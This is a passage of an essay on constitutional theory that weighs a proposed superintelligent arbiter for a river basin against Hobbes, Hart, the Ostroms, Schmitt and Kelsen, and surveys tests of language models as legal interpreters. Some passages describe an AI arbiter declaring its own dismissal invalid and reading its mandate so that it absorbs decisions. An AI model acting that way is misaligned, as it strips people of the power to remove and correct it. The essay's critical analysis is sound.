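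Hobbes also argued that the worst a government is likely to do to people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. When critics asked where subjects had ever acknowledged so unlimited a power, he asked where any kingdom had long been free from sedition. He added that even if people everywhere built their houses on sand, that would not show that they should. This is a weak reply if the question is whether an order can last without a final judge. Some federations have left open for decades who has the last word, and their members have not gone to war over it.

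Hobbes names no final judge of whether a sovereign can still protect its subjects. At the end of chapter 29 he allows that when it no longer can, they are free to protect themselves however they think best, and he leaves them to decide when that moment has come. This is a small exception to an argument that was supposed to have none, and Hampton made it the centre of her criticism. People who keep the right to defend their own lives have not given up all their rights, so the sovereign's position depends on their continuing judgment that obedience is worthwhile.

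Locke's solution works better for questions that can stay open. The units could disagree for years about whether the arbiter has gradually taken on too much. They cannot leave the diversion undecided in the same way, because the gates would stay as they are, and if they are shut, the basin authority has won without a ruling. A constitution can set a rule for such cases, for example that the gates stay shut until the dispute ends, but then whoever wrote the rule has made the choice.

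### Rules that no ruler made

The regress also has a legal form. A legislature gets its authority from laws, such as those in a constitution, and laws get their authority from the body that made them. According to *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stopped this regress at a rule. He called it the rule of recognition, the ultimate rule that determines which other rules in a legal system are valid (*The Idea of a Constitution*). Nobody has to have enacted this rule, because it exists through officials using it, much as a language exists through people speaking it.

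Suppose every judge, clerk and gate engineer in the basin treats a compact between the units as the highest law and checks other rules against it. On Hart's account, the question of who gave the compact its authority then has no further legal answer and needs none. The series of authorities ends in this shared practice, and no one person is above all the others.

Hobbes had considered something like this and rejected it. In chapter 26 he argues that an old custom has the force of law only because the sovereign has let it stand, since silence is sometimes a sign of consent. Even then, he says, the lawmaker must decide which customs are reasonable. He also thought that all laws, written and unwritten, need interpretation, and that through "the craft of an interpreter" a law can take on a meaning its maker never intended, so that "the interpreter becomes the legislator". The German jurist Carl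 Schmitt later concluded that the sovereignty of law really means the sovereignty of the people who administer it.

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus reads Hobbes differently. He thinks that, in Hobbes's theory, people agree to create a sovereign precisely because they know that principles of legality will apply to the sovereign too. The European Hobbes Society's *On David Dyzenhaus* contrasts this reading with Hobbes's statement that the authority of law consists "in the command of the sovereign only", but adds that Dyzenhaus does not deny that Hobbes's theory has elements of a command theory.

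On either reading, Hobbes needs some shared practice, because people have to know who the sovereign is before they can obey. Hobbes says that the sovereign's identity is evident in every commonwealth, and that anyone in doubt has only themselves to blame. Public registers and seals show that an order came from the sovereign, but they cannot show that this person, rather than a rival, is the sovereign. Who counts as sovereign seems to depend on the kind of common acceptance that Hart described.

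Vincent Ostrom found a similar gap in Hobbes's account of democracy. Hobbes allowed that the sovereign could be an assembly of all the citizens. In *The Meaning of American Federalism*, Ostrom (1991) replies that an assembly cannot act until its members share an understanding of how assemblies work. They need to know who may attend, when and where to meet, how many must be present and how to count the votes. The first assembly cannot create all these rules by voting, because it needs some of them before it can vote. Ostrom calls such rules constitutional and distinguishes them from the ordinary laws an assembly makes for its citizens. If people can enforce the constitutional rules against those who govern, even a sovereign assembly acts under rules that no ruler made.

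Hobbes's own account of how a state begins supports Ostrom. A crowd agrees to accept whoever the majority chooses as sovereign. Those who voted against the choice must also accept it because, Hobbes argues, they tacitly agreed to majority rule when they joined the gathering. So the rule that a majority binds everyone exists before the sovereign and is the source of the sovereign's position.

The natural defence of Hobbes is that founding rules matter only at the founding, because a sovereign assembly can change its own procedures and so isn't bound by them. Ostrom replies that people who could agree on one set of terms can also agree to give different tasks to different officials and hold each to account. He thinks Hobbes overlooked this partly because the people in Hobbes's state of nature fight without talking much. People who can talk can ask why seeking their own good left them all in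 misery.

Ostrom's objection shows that people can share rules before they have a ruler, but not that the rules will keep constraining a single body that applies them. It therefore supports having many units more than it supports giving them one superintelligent arbiter. Ostrom warned that a democracy that relies on one individual as its sole agent runs a great risk that the agent will become "the master who rules over society".

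### Checks that run in a circle

The regress goes upward only if every judge needs a greater one. Suppose instead that a court can annul decisions of the units' assembly, the assembly can dismiss the board of engineers that runs the gates, and the engineers can refuse to carry out unlawful orders from the court. Each body is then limited by one of the others, and the series needs no top because the checks form a circle.

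Hobbes thought that such a circle could not last long. In chapter 20 he assumes that limiting a power takes a greater power, and three bodies in a circle cannot each be greater than the next. He makes a more precise argument in chapter 26, against the lawyers' claim that only Parliament could control the common law. If someone else has the right to dissolve Parliament, Hobbes wrote, that person also has a right to control its members and "consequently to control their controllings". Control would then pass along a chain. If the court controls the assembly and the assembly controls the engineers, the court also controls the engineers, and the circle becomes a hierarchy.

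But control does not always transfer this way. An assembly that may dismiss an engineer does not gain the power to tell the engineer which court orders are lawful. Power over who holds an office is different from power over whether a decision is valid or whether anybody carries it out, and a body can be strong in one and weak in another. Hobbes's argument works where one of these powers also gives control over the others. For example, a king who could dissolve Parliament whenever it displeased him might well have controlled much of what Parliament did.

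Hobbes's other objection was that the circle would deadlock or break down. He described mixed monarchy as "three independent factions" and compared it to a man with two other men growing out of his sides. If one body controls taxes, another the army and a third must agree to the laws, the government may lack the money it needs to survive. Green thinks Hobbes was probably too pessimistic, since modern states give some branches independence so they can check the others. He adds that it would be interesting to see what happened if one branch seriously threatened another, as King and Parliament did in Hobbes's time. A circle is therefore logically possible, but whether it lasts depends on what the bodies in it want and can do.

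An arbiter can be part of such a circle. It might overrule the assembly on questions of jurisdiction while the assembly keeps the power to dismiss it. But someone could question whether a dismissal was lawful, for instance whether enough units had voted, or whether the constitution allows a dismissal in the middle of a case. That looks like a question about the meta-rules, which the proposal assigns to the arbiter. If the arbiter may declare its own dismissal invalid and the engineers obey, the assembly can remove the arbiter only if the arbiter consents.

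## Ostrom's answer: a constitution with no specialised enforcer

An arbiter that may rule on its own dismissal raises a problem that Vincent Ostrom treated as central to constitutional government. A constitution has to bind officials, but officials also enforce the rules. In 1972 Ostrom asked how those who hold the powers of government could enforce a constitution against themselves. Citing Rousseau, he compared this to expecting someone to enforce a contract he had made with himself.

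Hobbes and Austin both concluded that nobody could enforce a constitution against the ruler. Austin classed constitutional law as "positive morality", meaning moral sentiments about rulers that no court can enforce. Ostrom thought they were right about any state with a single centre of authority, and took this as a reason to avoid having a single centre. A constitution is a paradoxical contract with oneself only if the government is a single party. If a council, a court and an assembly hold separate powers, each can enforce the constitution against the others, and each has some reason to do so.

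### Six conditions

Ostrom drew his conditions from the American constitution and from *The Federalist Papers*, the essays in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended it. He began by distinguishing a constitution from ordinary law, which sets out what citizens may do. A constitution in his sense divides the powers of government among several bodies, in terms that somebody can enforce. Madison had warned against relying on "a mere demarkation on parchment". A clause requiring the river basin's arbiter to respect the units' independence would be an example. A clause that barred the arbiter from cases about religious sites, and let local courts refuse to apply any ruling it made in one, would be closer to what Ostrom had in mind.

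A government must also be unable to amend the constitution on its own. If a council could remove a limit by an ordinary vote, the limit would last only until the council wanted to cross it. Ostrom therefore required a separate and more demanding process for constitutional change. The proposed arbiter meets this condition on paper, since it has no formal power to alter the meta-rules.

The powers of government must then go to bodies that can act independently and can also block one another. Ostrom held that independence depends on having a veto. Citing Federalist 51 and neighbouring papers, he paraphrased Madison's argument that ambition can counter ambition. Members of an assembly can resist an overreaching president to defend their own offices, so they don't have to be public-spirited. In the United States, a bill needs one coalition to pass the House of Representatives, a different one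 to pass the Senate, and a third to survive a presidential veto. Ostrom expected such shifting coalitions to be too unstable for any of them to dominate for long. He thought stalemate could be useful because reforms that threaten the established authorities can happen only where stalemates are possible, but in a drought a stalemate also prevents the gates from being adjusted.

In this theory, overlapping jurisdictions are a safeguard, though the reformers of the 1950s had called them waste. Each person lives under several governments with limited powers, and someone who gets no remedy from one can try another. In his 1991 book, Ostrom also adopted Hamilton's requirement that each government be able to enforce its laws on individuals through its own executive and courts. Before 1789 the American Congress could pass resolutions but could not enforce them, because it stood over an organization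 of states and was not itself a government. An arbiter that addressed its rulings to whole cities and water authorities would have the same difficulty, which is one reason its designers might want to give it its own power to enforce them.

Individuals need rights that they can assert against officials in court, and the judiciary must itself be polycentric, by which Ostrom meant that judges decide independently of one another and of the government, under a common legal procedure. A judge has to find the facts and explain the reasoning, and appellate judges and the rest of the legal profession then criticize the decision. Ostrom thought that learned colleagues arguing in the open would reach better-reasoned decisions than subordinates in a chain of command. This works only if lawyers share basic concepts and methods of argument that other people can follow. Ostrom wrote that law is "no more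 than a mystery of high priests" if the public has no terms in which to challenge authority.

His last condition is that some citizens must be ready to disobey a law they believe to be unconstitutional, and to take the punishment if a court rules against them. This differs from Locke's appeal to heaven because the citizen leaves the question to a court. It is also the hardest condition to create by design, because citizens have to know the constitution well enough to recognize a violation. A polycentric order makes this harder in one respect. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, admits that people may struggle to tell which official is to blame for a bad result where many authorities overlap.

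### A judge without sword or purse

Ostrom supported his condition about the courts by citing *Federalist 78* (May 1788), where Hamilton called the judiciary the branch least dangerous to political rights because it has the least capacity to injure them. The executive holds the sword, while the legislature controls the purse and makes the rules that fix every citizen's rights and duties. The courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and they depend on the executive even to carry out their judgments.

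Hamilton's reassurance about judges depends on what they cannot do without help, not on their wisdom or modesty. People who defend the proposed arbiter as "only a judge" are relying on that weakness, but the proposal removes it. Enforcing agreements between units gives the arbiter the executive's power to use force, and interpreting the meta-rules at least borders on the legislature's power to prescribe rights and duties.

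A court with no force of its own can still strongly influence what the parties do. It may help most by changing what happens if they fail to agree, as one court did in a dispute over groundwater in southern California.

### The Raymond Basin

Pasadena and several neighbouring cities lie above the Raymond Basin, forty square miles of water-bearing sand and gravel at the foot of the San Gabriel Mountains. According to Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), users had been exceeding the basin's safe yield, roughly the amount that nature replaces in an average year, since 1913. Every pumper lowered the water level, which raised the others' costs, and a rival could take whatever water a pumper left in the ground.

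The law encouraged the race. Landowners above the basin had first claim to water for use on their own land. Cities and water companies that pumped it for use elsewhere were "appropriators", entitled only to the surplus. But an appropriator who openly took water beyond the surplus for five years could gain a "prescriptive" right to it, at the landowners' expense. Since nobody knew whether there was a surplus, lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

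Pasadena pumped about as much as all the other producers together. From 1914 to 1923 it refilled the basin with captured floodwater, which benefited everybody. In the 1930s it tried and failed to negotiate a joint reduction in pumping, and in 1937 it sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers.

The trial court first referred the case to the state's Division of Water Resources for a study of the basin. The draft report took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. It put withdrawals at 29,400 acre-feet a year and the safe yield at 21,900. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot. The book gives the excess as 8,500 acre-feet, but its own figures differ by 7,500.)

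The parties now had a single account of the problem. They also faced a different penalty for failing to agree. Before the lawsuit, failure meant a return to the pumping race, but now it meant that a judge would decide who bore the cut, and nobody could predict how. Elinor Ostrom illustrates the choice with simplified numbers, in acre-feet a year:

| | Landowners | Appropriators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
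| Pumping before any cut | 12,000 | 18,000 | 30,000 |
| The judge finds there was no surplus | 4,000 | 18,000 | 22,000 |
| The judge puts the landowners first | 12,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| Everyone takes the same proportional cut | 8,760 | 13,140 | 21,900 |

The landowners risked losing two-thirds of their water in court, and the appropriators more than two-fifths. A proportional cut would reduce each group's water by 27 percent. Pasadena pressed for negotiations, and within six months all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement. It helped that one lawyer, Kenneth Wright, represented 16 of them. The signatories declared that each had gained prescriptive rights against all the others, so nobody's claim came first and everyone would reduce pumping in proportion. One of the two holdouts signed six months later, but the other, the California-Michigan Land and Water Company, never did.

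After a short trial, Judge Collier adopted the parties' plan instead of devising his own. He signed the judgment on December 23, 1944, according to the *History of The Raymond Basin Adjudication*. The company appealed, arguing among other things that the experts had the hydrology wrong.

In *City of Pasadena v. City of Alhambra* (1949), the California Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Gibson, held that the agreement could not bind a company that had refused to sign it, and determined the company's rights as if there had been no agreement. It still upheld the proportional cut, because each side had kept or gained a right to continue pumping. Those who pumped beyond the safe yield had invaded the others' rights to future water, but the others had gone on pumping too.

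The court's figures are for the western part of the basin, where the company had its wells. The safe yield there was 18,000 acre-feet, and average pumping was 24,000. The trial court had started from the most that each party had pumped continuously over five years, and these amounts came to 25,608 acre-feet in total. Users outside the case took another 340. Each party's share was therefore:

permitted pumping = previous amount × (18,000 − 340) / 25,608 ≈ 0.69 × previous amount

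Gibson put this at about two-thirds of what each party had been pumping.

The trial court made the Division of Water Resources the "watermaster" to supervise the result. The parties paid two-thirds of its costs and the state paid the rest. The watermaster measures what everyone pumps and sends the figures to all the users each year, but it avoids punishing anybody. An official explained in 1960 that the staff wanted to "stay as neutral as possible" to encourage voluntary cooperation. Anyone with a water right can take a violator to court. Right-holders who are dissatisfied with the watermaster can ask the court to appoint another.

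In the West Basin, nearer the coast, the Moneta Water Company exceeded its allocation for a couple of years. The watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the company, which soon began to comply. Elinor Ostrom found that violations had been insignificant in the Raymond Basin over 45 years, and in two other basins with similar settlements over 35 and 27 years.

No single person or body did the whole of the arbiter's job. State engineers established the facts, and the company could cross-examine the engineers and present its own evidence. The parties wrote the terms, and two levels of court decided whether the terms were lawful. The watermaster kept the records, and the users decided whether to sue. The court had great influence because the threat of an unpredictable judgment made the parties bargain seriously, but it did not run the basin.

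But the process was slow. The lawsuit took seven years to reach a judgment and another five in the state's highest court. The West Basin case had around 500 parties, took 16 years to reach judgment and cost about $3 million. During an interim agreement there, the city of Hawthorne saved at least $100,000 by pumping more than its share while its neighbours held back, and it gave way only after losing in court. In the emergency diversion, the city and the basin authority have a few days. A superintelligence could probably have produced the engineers' report in that time, which is a good argument for using one as an expert but a weaker one for letting it also make and enforce the decision.

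A follower of Hobbes would add that the courts belonged to the State of California, which could compel Hawthorne to obey. The objection seems fair, because the Raymond Basin shows how a court can settle a dispute without ruling the parties once a working legal system exists, but not what keeps that system working. Vincent Ostrom would answer that his six conditions do, but the basin is not independent evidence for them.

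### The arbiter as specialized enforcer

After listing his conditions, Ostrom wrote that nobody had yet conceived a system of government in which a constitution "can be enforced by a specialized enforcer". He thought that only a constitution that spreads authority widely, among independent bodies and among persons, could enforce itself. (Game theorists have since modelled constitutions of this kind.)

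A single arbiter with all three functions is a specialised enforcer. The theory behind Ostrom's definition counts against this arrangement, although its defenders can point out that the units keep their own powers and so provide the many centres of decision-making that the definition requires. Under the arbiter, a religious community that loses a case about its site has no other jurisdiction to try. Because there is only one judge, no independent colleagues review the reasoning. A citizen who disobeys a ruling to test it brings the question back to the arbiter that issued the ruling. The separate amendment process survives, and the units may still hold vetoes against each other. They hold one against the arbiter only if they can replace it or refuse to carry out its rulings.

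Ostrom's sentence reports a gap in political thought as of 1972 and does not prove that nobody could ever fill it. It appears to rest on a dilemma. If other bodies can hold the enforcer to the constitution, they are enforcers too, and there is no single specialized enforcer. If they cannot, the enforcer is again keeping a contract with itself. The dilemma seems sound, but it leaves room for an arbiter that does most of the enforcing while others retain enough power to enforce the constitution against it.

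Someone who trusts the arbiter could accept the second possibility. Ostrom was writing about human officials, who have ambitions, and people might build a superintelligence that reliably kept its promises even when nobody could force it to. If they succeeded, the contract with oneself would hold. But the units would have given up an enforceable constitution and would depend on the arbiter's character, like the subjects of Pettit's kindly master. They would also lose the protection independent judges give against honest mistakes. Parties can appeal when a court misreads a rule in good faith, but an arbiter that sincerely misunderstood its own limits would keep enforcing its mistake.

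### Can a polycentric order have a monocentric judge?

Ostrom conceded that a polycentric system can contain monocentric elements, which gives the arbiter's defenders a better argument. He mentioned a fully integrated monopoly as one possible structure for a public service. If a region can have a single water company and remain polycentric, perhaps it can also have a single judge of jurisdiction.

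The reply depends on what the monopoly controls. A water company with no competitors still operates under rules that courts can enforce, and a customer or a neighbouring city can sue it. The arbiter would have a monopoly on applying the rules. Ostrom treated polycentricity in the legal community and in constitutional rule as preconditions for polycentricity in public services, but did not claim the reverse. His theory can therefore accommodate many monopolies in services such as waterworks and fire brigades, but it has much more trouble with one at the constitutional level. A narrower arbiter might fit within the concession, for example one that only measured river levels, or one that ruled on jurisdiction but left enforcement and constitutional disputes to others.

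Aligica and Tarko give some support to a different defence, that the arbiter would be impartial because it is an outsider. They observe that outsiders often enforce a system's rules, and that being outside can make a judge impartial, as when the judge in a commercial dispute is not a trader. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that belonged to no city and drank no water would be an ideal judge. But the commercial judge belongs to another system, the judiciary, and is one of many judges under its rules. Aligica and Tarko describe such a judge as the point where two polycentric systems meet. The arbiter would be outside all the units and would have no colleagues.

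### Whether monocentricity spreads

A single monocentric part might also change the parts around it. Aligica and Tarko develop Ostrom's conjecture that polycentricity in one domain tends to encourage polycentricity in others. Markets need enforceable contracts, which favours independent judges, who in turn need a political system and a constitution that protect them. Aligica and Tarko suggest that monocentricity may spread in the same way, and that a domain under a single authority "strives for monocentricity in other domains". If so, a mix of the two would be unstable.

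In the river basin, the pressure could come from sensible decisions by the units. A city would hire lawyers who were good at predicting the arbiter's rulings, and draft its agreements in terms the arbiter had already interpreted. Local courts might stop working out their own answers to questions of jurisdiction, since the arbiter's answers would replace them. Each step would make the units more dependent on the arbiter, and so make it harder to replace.

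This is plausible, but Aligica and Tarko say only that one can imagine monocentricity spreading, and they don't measure how strong the pressure is. It cannot be very strong everywhere, since many cities have had fire brigades, which are strict hierarchies, for generations without becoming dictatorships.

The American political bosses of the late nineteenth century are a closer test. Ostrom describes how a boss could build a party organization, fill a city's separate offices with people who took his orders, and so make a formally polycentric government monocentric. Bosses succeeded in several cities and some states. Ostrom concluded that formally dividing power is not enough to keep a government polycentric, and that rivals must also be free to compete for office. Yet in nearly two hundred years no boss gained control of all the centres of decision in the United States. The centres were too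 numerous, with different electorates and terms of office, and even the most successful bosses remained exposed to decisions they did not control.

So monocentricity did spread, but bodies outside its control limited how far. This is only partly encouraging for an order with a superintelligent arbiter. A city boss had state and federal authorities above him and rivals who could run against his candidates. The arbiter would sit above the units, and its rulings would apply to all of them from the start.

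The arbiter's defenders would probably find more support in Polanyi than in Ostrom. In Ostrom's reading, Polanyi doubted that government itself could be polycentric and left its ultimate authority to an oligarchy. Defenders could argue that a superintelligence might do the oligarchy's work better, but they would then have to admit that it rules. They would also be asking for more than Polanyi allowed, because he counted the courts among the institutions that work by mutual adjustment, and the arbiter would take every dispute between governments away from the courts.

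## Whether the one who interprets the rules makes them

The proposed arbiter could not amend the constitution, but it could decide what the constitution means. Hobbes doubted that this difference mattered much. Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, later expressed the same doubt in a March 1717 sermon before King George I on the nature of Christ's kingdom, in words that lawyers still quote. He said that whoever has "an absolute authority to interpret any written, or spoken laws" is the true lawgiver, rather than the person who first wrote or spoke them.

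Hoadly was attacking churchmen who claimed that Christians must accept their reading of scripture. He argued that Christ had given his law once and had never since stepped in to correct its interpreters. If believers had to accept the interpreters' explanations, he reasoned, the interpreters ruled a kingdom of their own, whether or not they agreed with Christ.

Hoadly also limited his claim, though people who quote it often leave the limit out. In the full sermon, which Jared Sparks reprinted in *Collection of Essays and Tracts in Theology* (1823), he allows that human societies can let others interpret their laws without much harm, because their legislators are still present, can see what is happening, and can resume interpreting the laws themselves. By this standard, the arbiter becomes the lawgiver only if the units cannot correct its readings.

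In principle, the units can overturn the arbiter's reading of a rule by amending the constitution. But if an amendment needs two-thirds of the units, a reading survives as long as slightly more than a third of them like its results, and the arbiter would also interpret any amendment that passed.

### A final ruling can still be wrong

Hart answered Hoadly in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a game in which the players keep their own score and mostly agree about it. They then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The players' opinions of the score no longer affect the result, but the scoring rule does not change, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run still counts, even though the scorer is wrong.

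Hart contrasted cricket, where a scorer's ruling can be final without being infallible, with a game he called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer decides. No ruling in that second game could be mistaken. Hart thought that courts, like cricket scorers, could make final rulings that were wrong, so he rejected the slogan that the constitution is whatever the judges say it is. He admitted that players can tolerate a few bad calls and still be playing cricket, but that if bad calls become frequent and everybody accepts them, the game turns into scorer's discretion.

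This reply works only if the players have independent access to the rule. They know what a run is without asking the scorer, and they saw the batsman stand still. Without that knowledge, they could not tell a wrong ruling from a right one. An honest scorer might still be applying the rules of cricket, but nobody else could confirm it. In the river basin, the units would need lawyers whose understanding of the constitution did not come entirely from the arbiter's rulings, and hydrologists with measurements of their own. (Reasoning that no human could follow would make this harder still.)

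Hart's account also assumes that there are many judges. He writes that standards of correct judging exist only while most judges of the time adhere to them and people treat a departure as wrong even when they cannot reverse it. The arbiter would have no colleagues, so the units' lawyers and officials would have to maintain the standard by continuing to criticize rulings they had to obey.

Hart conceded part of Hoadly's point. General words have what he calls an open texture, meaning that their application is clear in some cases and doubtful in others. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. In a doubtful case the judge has to choose, and that choice makes some new law. The more doubtful cases the arbiter decides, the more it would act as a lawgiver. A large share of its cases would probably be doubtful,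 since governments with competent lawyers seldom fight over questions with clear answers.

### How rulings turn into rules

A judge who hears disputes for decades can make a great deal of law, even if each doubtful case adds only a little. In *Courts* (1981), the political scientist Martin Shapiro started with a triad in which two people who cannot settle a quarrel ask a third to decide it. The triad is fragile because, after the decision, the loser sees two people allied against one. Shapiro thought courts cope by substituting law and office for consent. The loser then submits to a rule and an official, which is easier than submitting to an acquaintance who took the other side.

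Stone Sweet (1999), in *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance*, used the triad to explain how a judge's rulings can grow into a system of government:

1. Two parties make an agreement. Circumstances change, and they come to read its terms differently.
2. They take the dispute to a judge, because each expects this to cost less than ending the relationship.
3. The judge has to disappoint somebody without appearing biased, and so justifies the decision by a rule that existed before the dispute.
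4. The justification is more general than the decision. It tells everybody in a similar position what they may do.
5. To show that the power to make such rules has limits, the judge promises to treat like cases alike. The justification becomes a precedent.
6. The parties plan around the precedent. They write new agreements in its terms and bring new disputes about what it covers, which returns them to the second step.

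This sequence can occur without anyone wanting power. Stone Sweet's main example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that took effect in 1948. The diplomats who ran it kept lawyers out. Small panels, usually of diplomats, heard disputes only if both states agreed, and were originally meant to help the two sides settle. In 1970 the United States gave its cases to trade lawyers, who filed detailed briefs. Panels gave detailed answers, which the lawyers used to plan their next cases. States filed 207 complaints up to 1989, 72 percent of them after 1969. The average ruling grew from 7 pages before 1970 to 48 pages after 1985.

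The member states refused to recognize these rulings as precedents, but lawyers and panels cited them anyway. In 1986, the European Community brought a case against Japan over taxes on alcoholic drinks. The panel announced a general rule that a state must tax directly competitive products equally. It then described what a lawful tax system would look like, and Japan adopted a similar one. In the 1980s, states complied with 74 percent of the rulings against them.

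The GATT is strong evidence that a judge with no power to legislate can end up making rules, but weaker evidence that the judge becomes a ruler, because the states could have stopped the process. They chose to strengthen it, replacing the GATT's voluntary panels in the 1990s with the compulsory courts of the World Trade Organization. Later, one powerful member, the United States, complained among other things that the organization's Appellate Body treated its own rulings as precedents. It took interpretation back, in Hoadly's terms, by blocking new appointments to the body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear an appeal.

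Stone Sweet's model also leaves out force. His judge looks for a ruling that both sides will obey, which keeps the judge's rules close to what they can accept. An arbiter that enforced its own rulings would have less reason to keep its rules acceptable to the parties.

### Jurisdiction over jurisdiction

GATT panels also made rules about their own powers. Stone Sweet reports that by the end of the 1980s, the panels' case law allowed them to assess measures no state had taken, answer questions the complaining state had not raised, and publish a ruling after the parties had settled.

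Courts commonly have some version of competence-competence, the power to rule on their own jurisdiction. For example, Article 36 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice empowers the court to decide any dispute about whether it has jurisdiction.

There is a practical reason to let an arbiter rule on objections to its own authority. Suppose the religious community in the water case argues that the arbiter has no authority over sacred sites. If the objection were enough to stop the case, any party that expected to lose would raise it. Sending the objection to a second body would only restart Hobbes's regress. That leaves the arbiter to decide. Many systems let a court or arbitrator rule first and let another court review the ruling.

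The proposal makes it harder to keep this power away from the arbiter. The arbiter's first function is to settle disputes about which body may decide a question, including disputes about whether the arbiter itself may decide it. The drafters could write an exception for sacred sites, but the parties would then disagree about what counts as a sacred site, and the arbiter also interprets the meta-rules.

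Competence-competence, a court's power to decide its own jurisdiction, does not by itself make the court the highest authority. A court can use this power to turn cases away. In 2016 the International Court of Justice declined, by its president's casting vote, to hear the Marshall Islands' case against Britain over nuclear disarmament. The power becomes dangerous when nobody else can review the court's rulings or refuse to carry them out.

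### Schmitt and Kelsen on the guardian of the constitution

Two jurists argued in 1931 over whether any court should have such a role. Germany's parliament was deadlocked, and its president was governing largely by emergency decree. Carl Schmitt, in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, argued that the president should protect the constitution. Hans Kelsen, who had helped design Austria's constitutional court and had served on it, replied later that year in *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?*

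Schmitt thought a court's proper work was to apply settled rules to the facts of a case. When the dispute is about what the constitution itself means, there is no settled rule to apply, and whoever resolves it decides what the constitution contains. Schmitt considered this legislation, even when a judge does it. He concluded that giving such questions to judges would turn them into politicians without making politics more lawful. He preferred a guardian with open political authority, and he thought a president elected by the whole people could stand above the political parties.

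Kelsen answered that every judgment settles something the statute left open, so judges and legislators differ only in how much law they make. If making law disqualified a constitutional court, it would disqualify every other court too. He thought the bodies most likely to break the constitution were those whose powers it limited, above all parliament and the government. Under the German constitution the president shared in the government's powers, so a president who guarded the constitution would be judging his own case. A court suited the task better because it had no share in the power it checked. Kelsen admitted that words such as "justice" and "equality" would give a court far more power than anyone intended, and he advised drafters to leave them out.

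Schmitt was right that a decision on a disputed constitutional clause is partly political. But Kelsen had the better answer about who should make it, and events in Germany soon supported him. In July 1932 the president issued a decree that let the chancellor take over the government of Prussia, the largest German state. Prussia sued. The president was plainly a party to the dispute, and Schmitt argued the national government's side in court. In October the court ruled that the takeover was only partly lawful, and the national government stayed in control of Prussia.

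The arbiter's defenders would side with Kelsen, but his argument covers only part of their proposal. It supports an independent body that interprets the constitution and has no other power. An arbiter that also enforced agreements between units would exercise a power that the constitution is supposed to limit, and would judge its own use of that power.

### Three readings of "able to handle it"

The meta-rule in the water case gives a decision to the smallest unit "able to handle it". An arbiter could reasonably read "able" in its ordinary sense, as having the staff, equipment and information to carry out the decision well. On this reading the city wins, because it runs its own waterworks and can operate a diversion safely.

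The arbiter could also rule for the basin authority by accepting its view that a city cannot handle a decision that harms outsiders. This reading fits the purpose of the clause, since leaving decisions to small units makes sense only if they bear the consequences.

Neither reading is a mistake. An impartial arbiter would have to pick one for reasons outside the text, and its choice would then apply to other cities in later droughts.

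A superintelligence could defend a third reading. To handle something means to handle it adequately, and what counts as adequate depends on the alternatives. Nobody would call a village clinic "able to handle" heart surgery if a hospital were twenty minutes away. Suppose that the city would foresee 80 percent of the serious harms that a diversion might cause, the basin authority 90 percent and the arbiter 99 percent. Let q be a unit's score and t the score it needs. The clause then becomes:

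the decision belongs to the smallest unit for which q ≥ t

The result depends on how the arbiter sets t.

| Standard | Required score (t) | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and modest | 75 | The city |
| Fixed and strict | 85 | The basin authority |
| Within 5 points of the best available | 94 | No unit |

Under the last standard, the required score rises whenever the arbiter improves. Once the arbiter performs every task much better than the units do, no unit counts as able to handle anything, even though the constitution's text hasn't changed. The clause would then assign the decision to nobody, and the arbiter would have to fill the gap. It could do so in good faith, and fewer people might suffer harm. A human court could hardly adopt this reading, because it could not claim to run a waterworks better than the city does.

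Drafters can guard against this reading. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act in areas it shares with its members only if the members cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better. A similar clause for the basin would exclude the third reading, but it would not settle the choice between the first two, and somebody would still have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

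### Language models as interpreters

Legal scholars have begun to test how AI systems handle choices like these. They have tested language models, many now out of date, so the results are a poor guide to how reliable a superintelligence would be. The results are more useful for showing which problems greater ability might remove.

Inconsistency is one such problem. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested leading models on 500 difficult legal questions, asking each question 20 times. A model counted as unstable on a question if it did not always name the same winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. For comparison, the Virginia Supreme Court once removed a judge who had tossed a coin to resolve a custody case.

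In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide the issues in two US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action. The two models were very consistent with each other, but their answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the question. Both models also reversed themselves in every case when the researchers raised counterarguments that any first-year law student could have made. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), models' answers to yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of legal words also varied with the wording of the question, and matched human judgments moderately at best.

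A more capable system would probably not yield to a student's argument, but somebody would still have to frame the question. The city would ask whether it can operate the diversion safely, while the basin authority would ask whether the city can answer for the costs. Under Coan and Surden's proposed "law of conservation of judgment", automation can move value judgments from one person or stage to another but cannot remove them. If the arbiter framed its own questions, it would be making those judgments itself.

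Some of the evidence favours the machines. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not, whereas the human judges had responded to sympathy. Posner has also compared AI and human judges on choice of law, the question of which place's law governs a dispute, which resembles the arbiter's work on jurisdiction. There too the human judges were inconsistent, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

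However, consistency can hide reasonable disagreement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models' judgments of what is reasonable with people's. The models tracked human judgments fairly well overall, but their answers clustered tightly where people's varied widely. On a question about immigrant detention, the models' answers were higher than people's in about 94 percent of pairings. Human judges who differ this much are unpredictable, but their disagreements show that a question has more than one reasonable answer. A single arbiter would give one answer, with no dissent to show how close the case had been.

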